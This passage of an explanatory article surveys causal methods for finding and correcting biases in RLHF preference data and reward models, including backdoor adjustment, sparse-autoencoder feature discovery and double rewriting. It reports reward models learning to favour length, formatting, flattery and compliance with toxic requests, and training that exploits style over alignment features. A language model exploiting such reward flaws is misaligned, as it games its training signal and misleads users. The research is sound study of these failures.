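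The same paper offers a way to detect this, but not to correct it fully. Its reward models predict a range of scores for each response instead of one number. In one version, differences between responses accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the two combined. From a drop like that, developers can infer that something important is missing from the records, but they still have to find out what it is.

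### Adjusting for a confounder that somebody recorded

If the confounder is in the records, statisticians can compare people within each group and then average over the groups. This is the backdoor adjustment. For a confounder u, it replaces the observed share of choices with

P(L(t) = 1) = Σ P(L = 1 | T = t, U = u) · P(U = u),

where the sum runs over the possible values of u. Applied to the jargon example, it takes the experts' 80% and everyone else's 30% and weights them by the groups' shares of the population: 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40%. The raw data had shown 75%. Nobody had to assign prompts at random to get the right average, but somebody did have to record who was an expert.

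Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, apply this adjustment to DPO, which doesn't use a separate reward model. They assume that the records include every confounder. For HH-RLHF, they treat the objective, helpfulness or harmlessness, as the confounder. For SHP, a dataset of Reddit posts in which upvotes determine the preferred reply, they use the forum, because a forum for academics and one about anthropology have different questions and standards.

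With three small language models, the method raised accuracy on unseen SHP comparisons from 59–61% to 64%. Accuracy on HH-RLHF rose by one to three percentage points. When another model judged the trained models' writing, the differences were small, and the largest model scored slightly lower on HH-RLHF than with ordinary DPO (57.5% against 58.2%).

The adjustment probably doesn't explain these gains. The formula requires the choice that annotators would make under each objective. The training algorithm inserts several objectives or forum names into each prompt and rewards the model for predicting the *same* winner under all of them, although the annotator judged under only one. This teaches the model to ignore the inserted text, which may be useful regularisation but doesn't compute the average in the formula. The test comparisons came from the same confounded sources as the training data,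 so higher accuracy on them can't show that the confounding is gone.

Lack of overlap is also a problem. Workers ask for help hacking a phone when they are testing for harm, and hardly ever when they want assistance. The backdoor formula includes a term for how helpfulness annotators would judge responses to that request, and HH-RLHF has almost no data on this. Le and colleagues acknowledge that unrecorded confounders would leave the adjustment incomplete, but the adjustment can also fail with a recorded confounder if some of its values never occur with some prompts.

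### Learning to leave out a feature

Sometimes developers know which feature they want the reward model to ignore but cannot collect comparisons that separate it from everything else. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes removing that feature from the model's input. A network compresses each prompt and response into latent variables and separates those statistically related to the unwanted feature from those independent of it. The reward model receives only the independent ones.

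They prove that this division can be recovered from data if the text is an invertible function of the latent variables, meaning that no two settings of the variables produce the same text, and if the unwanted feature visibly shifts the distribution of the variables related to it. A feature with two values, such as present and absent, can be enough. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) has a similar theorem about separating reward-relevant factors from spurious ones that also requires an invertible relationship.

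To test the method, Ng and colleagues put "Yes, you are right." in front of responses in the training data so that the phrase usually went with the correct answer. They then weakened this pattern step by step in the test data. At the worst step, an ordinary reward model was right 47% of the time, slightly less often than one that gave random scores, while theirs was right 63% of the time. A second test used shoe reviews in which mentions of colour or size had gone with positive or negative sentiment. In the worst case, the ordinary model was right 31% of the time and theirs 60%.

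These are good results for a planted phrase with no connection to quality. Length would be harder to handle, because the method discards everything statistically related to the unwanted feature. Thorough responses tend to be longer, so some of the information about thoroughness would be lost too.

Ng and colleagues also propose comparing annotators when developers can't name the unwanted feature. They assume that each annotator's approval is a weighted sum of a few latent variables, that every annotator cares about all the legitimate variables, and that no spurious variable influences all of them. The legitimate variables are then the ones all annotators share, and the researchers prove that the data reveal them under some further conditions on variety.

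This depends on annotators having different weaknesses. If one is swayed by length and another by flattery, what they share may well be good judgement. But the crowdworkers who overlooked errors in confident writing suggest that some weaknesses are widespread. Ng and colleagues say that a spurious factor that everybody uses would be indistinguishable from a real one. Their method can therefore find surface correlates and individual quirks, but an unwanted cause that influences every annotator would pass as a shared value. The opposite error is also possible, because a legitimate taste that only some people have, such as a parent's wish for a long bedtime story, would be lost.

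### Clicks, copies and reactions

Chatbot users produce much more feedback than paid annotators do, but they choose when to give it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training on feedback from users of the Meta AI chatbot, who could hold a finger on a response and select a "Love" reaction. The researchers assembled a million examples, overrepresenting loved responses to bring them up to 10%, and trained a reward model to predict the reaction. The model was biased against safety. Filtering the data with a safety classifier helped only marginally, so they kept the examples and relied on separate reward models for safety and helpfulness.

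A user who doesn't react to a response may have disliked it, or liked it and moved on. In *CausalRM*, Wang, Pan and colleagues correct for people's tendency to react mostly to responses they feel strongly about. They estimate each response's propensity, the probability that a user gives any feedback on it, and weight each piece of feedback by the inverse of that probability. If users react to 20% of factual answers and 2% of casual replies, each reaction to a factual answer counts five times and each reaction to a casual reply fifty times. Both kinds of response then have the influence they would have had if everybody had reacted. A second correction allows for users who press the wrong button or otherwise misreport what they think. The paper reports improvements of 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, two safety tests.

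Weighting of this kind requires overlap, meaning that every relevant type of response gets at least some feedback. It also requires that, for a given response, whether users react is unrelated to their opinion of it. Suppose half of a response's readers love it and half mildly dislike it. If 20% of the first group and 2% of the second react, about 91% of the reactions will be positive. A propensity that depends only on the response gives all these reactions the same weight, so the weighted share is still 91%, even though only 50% of readers love the response.

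Copying is harder still to interpret, because there is no action that means disapproval. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) assume that a user copies a response when two hidden events both occur: the user is satisfied with the response, and the user is in a situation where satisfied people copy. Their method estimates the probability of each event and uses both estimates to calculate how likely an uncopied response is to have been good. They prove that the resulting reward model is unbiased if the estimated probabilities are correct.

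That condition matters most because the logs record only how often people copy a response. A rate of 30% could mean that 60% of users were satisfied and half of those copied, or that 30% were satisfied and all of them copied. Swapping satisfaction and the inclination to copy in the formula for the copying rate leaves the rate unchanged. Telling them apart requires information from outside the logs, such as a survey of some users who copied nothing. The experiments could not expose this problem as it would occur in real use, because they simulated the copying from datasets that already contained explicit ratings.

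### The annotator's state of mind

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes a confounder that, unlike expertise or an assigned objective, would change during the work. Annotators who spend weeks on distressing material may come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. There is no direct evidence for this hypothesis yet. The documented cases of psychological strain come mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and nobody outside the companies knows how often the same people also compare chatbot responses.

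Suppose a fifth of the labels come from strained annotators, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick the more validating response. The overall share choosing that response rises by 0.2 × 15 = 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%. Adding more annotators under the same conditions won't correct this, because the errors all favour the same kind of response. In a Bradley-Terry model, moving from 50% to 53% raises the score difference by about 0.12. With a drift penalty of β = 0.1, full optimisation would multiply the odds of the validating response by e^(0.12/0.1), or about 3.3.

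Shared working conditions would also make the labels less informative than the same number of independent labels. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, their labels carry about as much information as those of 48 independent annotators. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these values for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Strain becomes a confounder when the distressing prompts that cause it arrive in batches, so that the most strained annotators judge most of the conversations about grief or abuse. If annotators see comparisons at random, strain isn't a confounder. A strained annotator's preference for comfort is then a real effect on choices, but one that developers don't want to reward.

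Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest checking whether the preference for validation grows with exposure, which would require companies' records of who labelled what and when. Outsiders can test only the finished models. They propose a pilot study that would give 200 prompts to three successive versions of the open Tulu 3 model and measure, among other things, how early and how often each validates the user. A difference between versions would be worth explaining, but researchers couldn't trace it to anyone's working conditions.

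### Which assumptions data collection can meet

Developers can remove confounding by assigning comparisons to annotators at random, even if nobody thought to record the confounder. But annotators then judge answers to other people's questions, and may not know what those people needed. Having users judge responses to their own prompts avoids this problem, and those prompts are also closer to the ones a chatbot will receive. To keep the advantages of both designs, developers could have users judge responses to their own prompts and send a random sample of the same comparisons to other annotators. Where the two groups disagree, the prompt's author knew or wanted something the others didn't.

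Random assignment identifies the effect of a whole response on the people who read it, but not the separate effects of the features inside it, because the language model that wrote the response produced its length, tone and accuracy together. If longer responses are usually more accurate, they remain so no matter who reads them. The box example had no confounding, but we still couldn't use its comparisons to separate the effect of size from that of colour.

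Overlap therefore has to come from the choice of responses. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend targeted interventions in data collection rather than relying on whatever comparisons accumulate. Developers can search a large pool for pairs in which features that usually favour the same response favour different ones, such as a short accurate answer beside a long inaccurate one. They can also create such pairs by editing responses, or ask annotators to explain their choices in writing, which adds information the comparison leaves out. The selected pairs have to be informative but not so strange that annotators judge them differently from ordinary text.

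Consistency often fails in small ways. In the conversations that Bai and colleagues collected, each choice determined what the worker saw next, so a label late in a conversation may reflect the earlier turns. When OpenAI's contractors ranked up to nine responses together, a very bad one could have changed how they judged the rest. Shuffling the order and repeating some comparisons in isolation would show how large these effects are. If the earlier conversation matters, developers can also treat it as part of the prompt.

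Latent sufficiency is the hardest to check. Researchers can show that a list of features is incomplete by finding another feature that improves the prediction of choices, but failing to find one does little to show that the list is complete. They also need a list to test, and most preference datasets don't include one.

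## Finding which features a feedback dataset rewards

Sharma and colleagues chose their 23 features before testing which of them predicted approval. A regression like theirs can test whether a suspected feature, such as length or flattery, predicts approval, but it can't find a feature that nobody listed. Newer methods derive the list of features from the comparisons. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) applied one such method to seven public datasets and found familiar biases and some that would have been hard to guess.

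They call a feature a *measurable preference* if it varies between the two responses in a pair, so that the labels could in principle show what annotators think of it. If both responses in every pair take a secular view, or both take a traditional one, no number of labels will show which view annotators prefer. This is the overlap condition again. An *expressed preference* is a feature that predicts which response annotators chose. Despite the name, annotators need not have meant to convey it, so a surface correlate qualifies.

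Finding which preferences a dataset can measure requires no labels, so developers can check a set of responses before they pay anyone to compare them. PRISM and Community Alignment, for example, both asked people to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the topic. In Community Alignment, one model wrote four responses to each prompt under an instruction to express diverse values, and the responses differed in content, such as whether they mentioned the environment or social justice. So although participants received the same instructions, researchers can use the two datasets to answer quite different questions.

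### From pairs of responses to named features

The method begins with an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers (1,536 here) so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Subtracting response B's list from response A's gives a difference d. d contains a lot of information about how the responses differ, but its individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning.

A sparse autoencoder translates d into something more readable. It is a small neural network with two halves. The encoder computes 32 feature values from d and sets most of them to zero, and the decoder tries to rebuild d from the few that remain:

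z = keep-largest(W·d + b), d̂ = V·z + c.

Training adjusts W, b, V and c to make d̂ as close to d as possible. With an average of only about four non-zero values per pair, the network can't store every detail, so it reconstructs d best when each feature stands for a difference that recurs across many pairs, such as a list in one response and plain paragraphs in the other. In a batch of 100 pairs, the network keeps the 400 largest values, so a pair that differs in many ways can keep more than four.

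A positive value means that response A has more of the feature, and a negative value means B does. Most sparse autoencoders can't output negative values, but with that restriction a zero could mean either that neither response has the feature or that B has it, so Movva and colleagues removed the restriction.

Each dataset has its own autoencoder, usually with 32 features. That is very few for this technique, since researchers who use it to study the inside of a language model need tens of thousands. Using more features did not predict labels better, and more of the features were repeats. But on Community Alignment, 128 features yielded 72 that were distinct and reliably described, compared with 24 from the usual 32, so the shorter list is a convenient summary but probably incomplete.

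To name each feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs with especially high values of that feature and describes the difference they have in common. It does this five times with different examples. For each description, GPT-5-mini then reads 300 new pairs and marks which response fits the description better. The correlation between these marks and the feature's actual values is the description's *fidelity*. The researchers keep the best description of each feature and discard the feature if that description's correlation is not statistically significant.

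On average, 19.6 of the 32 features survived, compared with 4.9 when the researchers used principal component analysis, an older way of summarising data, instead of the autoencoder. But the average fidelity was only 0.33, so a description such as "refuses user's request" is a rough guide to when the feature is active. Movva and colleagues advise reading examples before relying on a description.

The labels come in only at the last step. For each feature, a logistic regression estimates

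P(A wins) = sigmoid(α + β·z + γ·ℓ),

where z is the feature's value and ℓ is the difference in word count. The researchers convert β into a change in win rate, which is A's predicted chance of winning when A has more of the feature, minus its chance when B has more of it, at the same difference in length. They also shuffle the order of the responses. A change of −31 points therefore means that, at equal length, the response with the feature wins about 34.5% of the time and its rival 65.5%.

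Controlling for length stops a feature from getting credit just because it tends to occur in longer responses. It also hides any part of a feature's effect that works through length. For example, worked examples make an explanation clearer and longer, so the regression may attribute some of their appeal to word count. The regression does not control for the other 31 features, so features that often occur together can share credit that belongs to one of them.

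### How much of the choice the features predict

Movva and colleagues use AUC (area under the curve) to compare the features with an ordinary reward model. AUC is the probability that a model gives response A a higher chance of winning in a randomly chosen comparison that A won than in one that A lost. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

The sparse features averaged 0.672 over five datasets, and a reward model based on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 averaged 0.766. The features achieved about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing, with only about four active in each pair. The gap was small on LMArena, where members of the public compare chatbots on their own prompts (0.700 against 0.716), and large on HH-RLHF (0.587 against 0.789).

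One likely reason for the gap on HH-RLHF is that the features describe the responses without the prompt. A direct answer may be good in the helpfulness half of that dataset and bad in the harmlessness half. Adding interactions between prompt and response to the embeddings raised their AUC on HH-RLHF only from 0.647 to 0.674. The method also mostly misses correctness, an important *good* reason for approval, because embeddings are unlikely to encode it. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems, before they started.

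Some annotators in Community Alignment explained their choices in writing, so the features could also be checked against those explanations. Across 5,000 pairs, GPT-5 judged that 60.4% of the explanations mentioned at least one of the four active features, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random. For instance, one annotator chose a cycling itinerary because the list format made the route easier to follow, and the pair's top feature was the use of a list.

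This is good evidence that the features describe differences readers notice, but weaker evidence about why annotators chose a response. The two responses differ on every active feature by definition, and people tend to mention differences when they explain a choice. GPT-5 was also instructed to ignore direction, so an annotator who *liked* a discussion of AI would count as a match for the feature "does not discuss AI". A feature could therefore match many explanations even if the regression had the sign of its effect wrong.

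### Datasets that reward opposite things

The table gives some of the effects that Movva and colleagues found, in percentage points of win rate.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | Concrete, practical suggestions | +36 |
| Community Alignment | Paragraphs instead of lists | −48 |
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
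| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |

Direct answers and structured formatting did well in almost every dataset, as earlier research would suggest. Most other effects were specific to one dataset. The researchers had GPT-5-mini label 10,000 pairs from each dataset for the same list of features, and several effects changed sign between datasets. Flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone clearly helped on LMArena but had the largest negative effect of any listed feature in PRISM. Reddit users favoured responses that took a critical stance, but Community Alignment's annotators did not.

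Developers often combine datasets like these to train one model, which can cause the same problem as pooling the two halves of HH-RLHF. The labels can conflict even if no annotator made a mistake, because a joke that suits a Reddit thread may not suit a conversation about abortion.

Annotators within a dataset disagree too. Paragraphs did badly in Community Alignment overall, but the researchers estimate that 18% of its annotators prefer them to lists. Adjusting this one feature for each person, using up to 16 of their conversations, raised the AUC on their other choices by as much as 1.1 points. The gain is small, but personalising formatting is also fairly harmless, whereas personalising political features could put users in an echo chamber.

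The refusal penalty on LMArena has more serious consequences. In the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one model had correctly refused a toxic request and the other had often complied, and users overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. A reward model trained on the LMArena labels picked the safe response on only 8.9% of RewardBench 2's safety questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. Movva and colleagues then reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature and trained again. Safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no significant loss on the rest of the benchmark.

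Only the labels changed in this experiment, so it shows that the original labels caused much of the reward model's unsafe behaviour. It doesn't show why users voted as they did. They may have wanted the forbidden content, or disliked the lecturing tone of the refusals. Refusal itself probably caused some of the disapproval, since people who ask for an explicit story are unlikely to vote for a response that won't write one. If so, the reversed labels describe these users less accurately than the originals did, because they replace the users' judgement with the developers'.

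### Compressing labels into written principles

A language model can also propose explanations directly. In Constitutional AI, a model uses written principles to label data. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses this by searching for the short list of principles that best allows a model to reconstruct existing labels.

Their algorithm shows a model one comparison at a time, along with the winner, and asks for principles that would explain the result, such as "select the more polite output". It groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The model then applies each remaining principle to every comparison in the dataset, voting for the first response, the second or neither. The algorithm keeps principles that apply to at least 10% of the comparisons and lead to more correct votes than incorrect ones. The best few form the "constitution".

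To test a constitution, Findeis and colleagues checked whether a model that had read it picked the same winners as the annotators. On AlpacaEval, a dataset of general human preferences, GPT-4o agreed with most labels without any principles, and adding them did not improve agreement. High agreement there is weak evidence that the principles are right, since the model's own preferences would produce it anyway. So the researchers reversed all the labels. GPT-4o on its own then agreed with 27% of them, and with a constitution derived from 65 reversed comparisons it agreed with 66% of new reversed labels. The principles must have contained information about the labels, because they overrode the model's own preferences.

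The researchers tested principles that might indicate bias. "Overly lengthy" responses won about 57% of the relevant comparisons in both PRISM and an earlier release of the LMArena data. Responses that put neutrality ahead of information won 58% in PRISM but only 41% in the LMArena data. The PRISM result fits the preference for a neutral tone that Movva and colleagues found in the same dataset with a very different technique.

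Movva and colleagues compared the two methods by taking the ten strongest features from each on five datasets. Of their 50 sparse features, 43 significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles tended to be general ones about answering directly or creatively, and they did not capture the LMArena users' dislike of refusals. But they were not redundant, since 21 of them remained significant when all the candidates for a dataset went into one regression. On the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, eight principles remained significant, compared with four sparse features.

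Automatic discovery can also reveal problems in reward model benchmarks. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a search through RewardBench 2 that found length and formatting features without being instructed to look for them. In the benchmark's "Focus" section, nine of the ten strongest features concerned form, such as length or the number of list items, and they mostly marked the losing response. A reward model could therefore gain points there by penalising long, heavily formatted text. In the section on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate features was significant, which could mean either that form does not help identify the winning response or that the search could not express the features that do.

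None of this shows which principle the annotators used. Findeis and colleagues say that they "do not show causality" and that several constitutions may explain the same data equally well. For the robot arm's annotator, "choose the larger box" and "choose the redder box" would both reconstruct every label.

### Why a coefficient is not a reason

In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised sustainability and eco-friendly options had a win rate 34 points lower. Movva and colleagues doubt that this reflects indifference to the environment, partly because 75% of the annotators identified as politically centrist or left-leaning, but mostly because the users in these comparisons had asked about something else. One user wanted ideas for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the losing response recommended renting or thrift shopping. Another, a beginner, wanted help building a website, and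 the losing response began with the environmental impact of web hosting.

If that explanation is right, annotators were penalising irrelevance. Relevance depends on both the prompt and the response, so a feature computed from the responses alone can't represent it. The regression instead finds the topic that was most often irrelevant in this dataset, perhaps because the model that wrote the responses was instructed to express diverse values.

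A feature can have a large negative coefficient even if annotators favor the same content on some prompts. As a hypothetical example, suppose 94% of the prompts in these pairs are unrelated to the environment, and responses that mention it win 30% of the time. On the other 6%, which are about the environment, responses that mention it win 80% of the time. Overall they win 0.94 × 30% + 0.06 × 80% = 33%, which corresponds to a change of −34 points. A reward model that applied this penalty everywhere would do well on the dataset, but it would mark down advice about insulation for a user who had asked how to reduce their household's emissions.

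Irrelevance may be only part of the explanation. The effect of the sustainability feature also varied significantly with annotators' politics and country, which suggests that values had some influence. The coefficient can't separate the influence of values from that of irrelevance.

People see the problem in the outfit example immediately because they have assumptions about which differences could plausibly matter. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. People assume the choice has something to do with class sizes or the liberal arts, not a preference for names early in the alphabet. A Bradley-Terry model doesn't include such assumptions, so the paper's method gets them from a language model, which writes reasons for choosing each option and condenses them into 10 or 15 named dimensions. In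 experiments on moral dilemmas and on films, with about 450 people each, a preference model restricted to these dimensions predicted new choices better than one restricted to random dimensions.

This should help to exclude absurd explanations, but annotators sometimes choose for reasons that no sensible person would propose. A model asked for good reasons to prefer one response might never mention a link to a page that doesn't exist. An explanation can also be plausible but wrong, as "these people don't care about sustainability" probably is in Community Alignment. The dimensions also captured only 6% of the variation between options for chatbot responses, compared with 14–17% for dilemmas, films and wines.

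Movva and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be sure their features causally affect human preference, but they argue that features "need not be causal in order for models to learn them". This is a good answer for a developer who wants to predict how training could go wrong. The sustainability penalty is a risk whether or not any annotator objected to sustainability, because a reward model can learn the correlation either way.

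But the reward model may not use a correlation that exists in the data. It might learn to detect irrelevance instead, which would predict the same labels and transfer better to new prompts. To find out, researchers have to examine the model, either by rewriting responses and seeing how the score changes or by looking at its internal features.

### Reading features inside a model

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model called SARM that makes its features explicit. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations halfway through a Llama 3 model, discarded the later layers and computed the score as a weighted sum of the features:

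r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_Mz_M.

Only the features active in a response contribute to its score, so one can list exactly which ones raised or lowered it. GPT-4o wrote the feature descriptions. A feature for harmful actions and advice had a negative weight, and one for ethical considerations had a positive weight. This transparency did not reduce accuracy, since the largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, slightly above the 72.5 of the best conventional reward model in the comparison.

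Zhang and colleagues also multiplied the weight of one safety feature by a constant. Scores rose for the preferred responses to safety prompts and barely changed elsewhere. A larger weight necessarily raises the score wherever the feature is active, so the result is informative because it shows that the feature was active mainly in cases that fit its description.

The descriptions are less exact than the weights. The texts that activated the "ethical considerations" feature include the stock closing line "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." The feature may therefore combine ethics with polite sign-offs, and rewarding one would have very different effects in training from rewarding the other. Movva and colleagues found that a generic closing question raised the win rate in HH-RLHF by eight points, so a reward model could well learn from human labels to favor such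 closings. *SparseRM* (2025) reports similarly mixed results for a reward model that judges truthfulness, whose strongest features include one for untrue remarks and another for jokes and pranks.

In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) froze two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and trained a small adapter that could only turn the model's sparse features up or down. They trained it with SimPO, a direct method like DPO, on labels from UltraFeedback. Because the features already had descriptions, the adapter's changes show which described features the objective encouraged the model to use more or less.

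Another model used the features' descriptions to sort them into style (formatting, punctuation, lists) and alignment (honesty, safety, ethics). The adapter raised style features' share of active features from 19% to about 50% in the smaller model and from 12% to about 42% in the larger one. Alignment features' share fell by roughly half in both. The researchers then disabled the adapter's changes to each group. In the smaller model, removing the alignment changes raised the training loss only from 2.58 to 2.63, while removing the style changes raised it to 5.12. Per feature, removing the style changes had about 37 times the effect of removing the alignment changes in the smaller model and nearly six times the effect in the larger.

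Disabling features is an intervention, so this is causal evidence about what lowers the loss, but it may not describe ordinary preference training. SimPO has no explicit penalty for drifting from the starting model, and the adapter pushed its features so far that the text became incoherent. The larger model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 34.7% to 0.2%, and its score on school maths problems fell from 76% to zero. When the researchers trained new adapters that could not change the style features, the win rate recovered only to 5.6%, though the smaller model's score on a truthfulness test rose from 56% to 60%. UltraFeedback's labels also come from a model's ratings, so even without these failures, the experiment would have shown how training exploits those labels rather than what people found persuasive.

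## Measuring the effect of one feature with rewritten responses

Researchers can test whether a feature affects a choice or a score by changing only that feature in a response. Two versions of a response that are meant to differ in only one feature are called a counterfactual pair. In the passport example, the pair would be response B with and without the invented link. Editing a response can create the difference researchers want to study, whereas a regression relies on differences already in the dataset.

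*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) made the idea familiar in language research. One of its tasks was to decide whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. People edited one of the two sentences so that the correct answer changed. With the original training data, a model that saw only the hypotheses reached 69% accuracy, although the answer is supposed to depend on both sentences. Its accuracy fell to 44% when the researchers added the edited examples to the training data, because the same hypothesis now appeared with different answers. Developers can use edited pairs to train reward models or purely for measurement.

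### Why simple comparisons mislead

Subtracting the average score of responses without a feature from the average score of responses with it can mismeasure the feature's effect on a reward model's scores, because the two groups may differ in other ways. Suppose positive sentiment adds 2 points to a score, typos subtract 1 point, and all of the negative responses in the data have typos but none of the positive ones do. The difference in averages is then 3 points. If sentiment had no effect on the score, the difference would still be 1 point.

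A language model asked to rewrite each response with the opposite sentiment will usually change other things too. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Leibo, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026) found that models significantly altered the meaning of people's essays even when told to correct only the grammar. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite responses, and the model nearly always corrected typos, whatever else the instruction asked for. If a rewrite scores higher than the original, some of the gain may come from the corrected spelling.

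### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues compare the rewrite with a rewrite of the rewrite instead of with the original response. GPT-4o makes a positive response negative and then positive again, and the estimate uses only the last two versions. GPT-4o has polished both, so the effect of the polishing should cancel out.

The method estimates three averages. Let R(1) be the score of a response with the feature and R(0) the score of the same response without it.

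- The average treatment effect (ATE) is the average of R(1) − R(0) over all responses.
- The average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) is the same average over responses that had the feature originally.
- The average treatment effect on the untreated (ATU) covers the responses that did not.

The ATE is the average of the other two, weighted by the number of responses of each kind. The ATT and ATU can differ a lot. A developer who worries that training will add flattery to plain responses needs the ATU, because it measures the effect of adding flattery to responses that lack it.

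To see the cancellation, suppose again that positive sentiment adds 2 points and typos subtract 1. This time every original response has typos, and every rewrite fixes them. A negative response without typos scores 0.

| Original response | Score of original | Score of first rewrite | Score of second rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, with typos | 1 | 0 (negative) | 2 (positive) |
| Negative, with typos | −1 | 2 (positive) | 0 (negative) |

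With a single rewrite, the estimated effect of positive sentiment is 1 − 0 = 1 for the positive response and 2 − (−1) = 3 for the negative one. The average depends on the mix of responses, and would be 1.4 if 80% were positive. With two rewrites, the estimate is 2 − 0 = 2 in both directions, which is correct.

In a similar example from the paper, a chatbot had asked a user what "task rabbit" meant. GPT-4o was asked to make this response more positive, and it replaced the question with a cheerful explanation of what the service Task Rabbit does. The score rose from 0.077 to 0.108. A second rewrite made the sentiment negative again but kept the explanation, and it scored 0.094. The estimated effect of sentiment is 0.031 points when the first rewrite is compared with the original, but 0.014 when it is compared with the second rewrite, which also contains the explanation.

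### The theorem and its two assumptions

Reber and colleagues divide everything about a response into the feature W, properties Z that rewriting never changes (such as the topic), and properties ξ that it might change (such as the spelling). They then make two assumptions:

- Rewriting errors do not depend on direction. After any rewrite, ξ is a random draw from the same distribution, whether the rewriter was adding the feature or removing it.
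- The score is additive. It equals A(x, W, Z) + B(x, ξ), where x is the prompt, so spelling is worth the same number of points at any sentiment.

By the theorem, the double-rewrite estimates of all three averages are then unbiased, as long as scores are bounded and the responses are drawn independently from a population that includes both kinds. Their typical error is proportional to 1/√n, so using four times as many responses halves it.

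The proof is mostly subtraction. For a response that had the feature originally, the expected difference between the second rewrite and the first is

[A(x, 1, Z) + E B(x, ξ)] − [A(x, 0, Z) + E B(x, ξ)] = A(x, 1, Z) − A(x, 0, Z).

The two B terms cancel because both rewrites draw ξ from the same distribution. What remains is also the feature's effect on the *original* response, because additivity means that spelling doesn't change this effect.

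Without additivity, this last step fails. Suppose the reward model adds 2 points for positive sentiment in clean text but only 0.5 in text full of typos. If the original responses are full of typos and a negative one scores −1, a positive one scores −0.5, so the true effect on these responses is 0.5. Double rewriting compares clean text with clean text, so it gives 2 in both directions. That is correct for clean text but four times the true effect on the original responses, and the error can't be detected from the estimates. For a chatbot that seldom makes typos, the effect in clean text may well be more useful.

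The assumption about direction can fail in two ways. If GPT-4o adds exclamation marks worth half a point whenever it makes a response positive, the double rewrite gives 2.5 for both positive and negative originals. (Exclamation marks are arguably part of positive sentiment, in which case 2.5 is correct.) Errors can also accumulate. If each rewrite loses detail worth 0.3 points, a response rewritten twice loses 0.6, and the estimates become 1.7 for positive originals and 2.3 for negative ones. Such a gap could come from accumulated errors or from a real difference between the ATT and the ATU.

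Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, avoid the accumulation by making both versions directly from the original, one with the feature and one without it. However, a rewriter may leave a response almost untouched if it already has the requested feature, which would bring back the problem with typos. They also use rewriters from three companies, since an effect that appears with all three is less likely to come from how one model rewrites.

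### What double rewriting found

Reber and colleagues tested the method on a feature whose true effect they knew. They added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then measured the effect of beginning with a vowel, which should be about zero. In one example, a review with many typos scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and fixed the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. The second rewrite began with a vowel again and also scored −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate for this review is therefore −2, and the double-rewrite estimate is 0. Over the whole dataset, the simple comparison and the single rewrite both showed a false penalty that grew as the researchers added typos, while the double rewrite stayed near zero.

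In another test, they used a sentiment classifier as the reward model and measured the effect of length, which should also be close to zero. They resampled the reviews to increase the correlation between length and positive sentiment, until all the positive reviews were long and all the negative ones were short. The simple comparison was badly wrong. The single rewrite did fairly well, but its estimate drifted below zero as the correlation grew. The double rewrite's estimate did not drift.

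The choice of method also changes conclusions about real reward models. Simple comparisons gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than double rewriting did, and smaller effects for sentiment. NCSOFT had designed one of the models to correct several biases of an earlier model, including a preference for length. Simple comparisons showed a big improvement. Double rewriting suggested that the earlier model had been less biased than it seemed, which left less to improve, and that the new model may have begun to penalise complexity. Reber and colleagues suggest that the "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of how researchers measured it.

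That may go too far, because the estimate only describes the kind of lengthening that GPT-4o does. When told to make an answer longer, GPT-4o decides whether to add examples, detail or padding. A language model trained with reinforcement learning could lengthen its answers in a different way that scores better. Still, strong correlations between length and score, like those Singhal and colleagues found, don't measure how much a reward model rewards length itself.

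The method is cheap. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

### Searching for features to test

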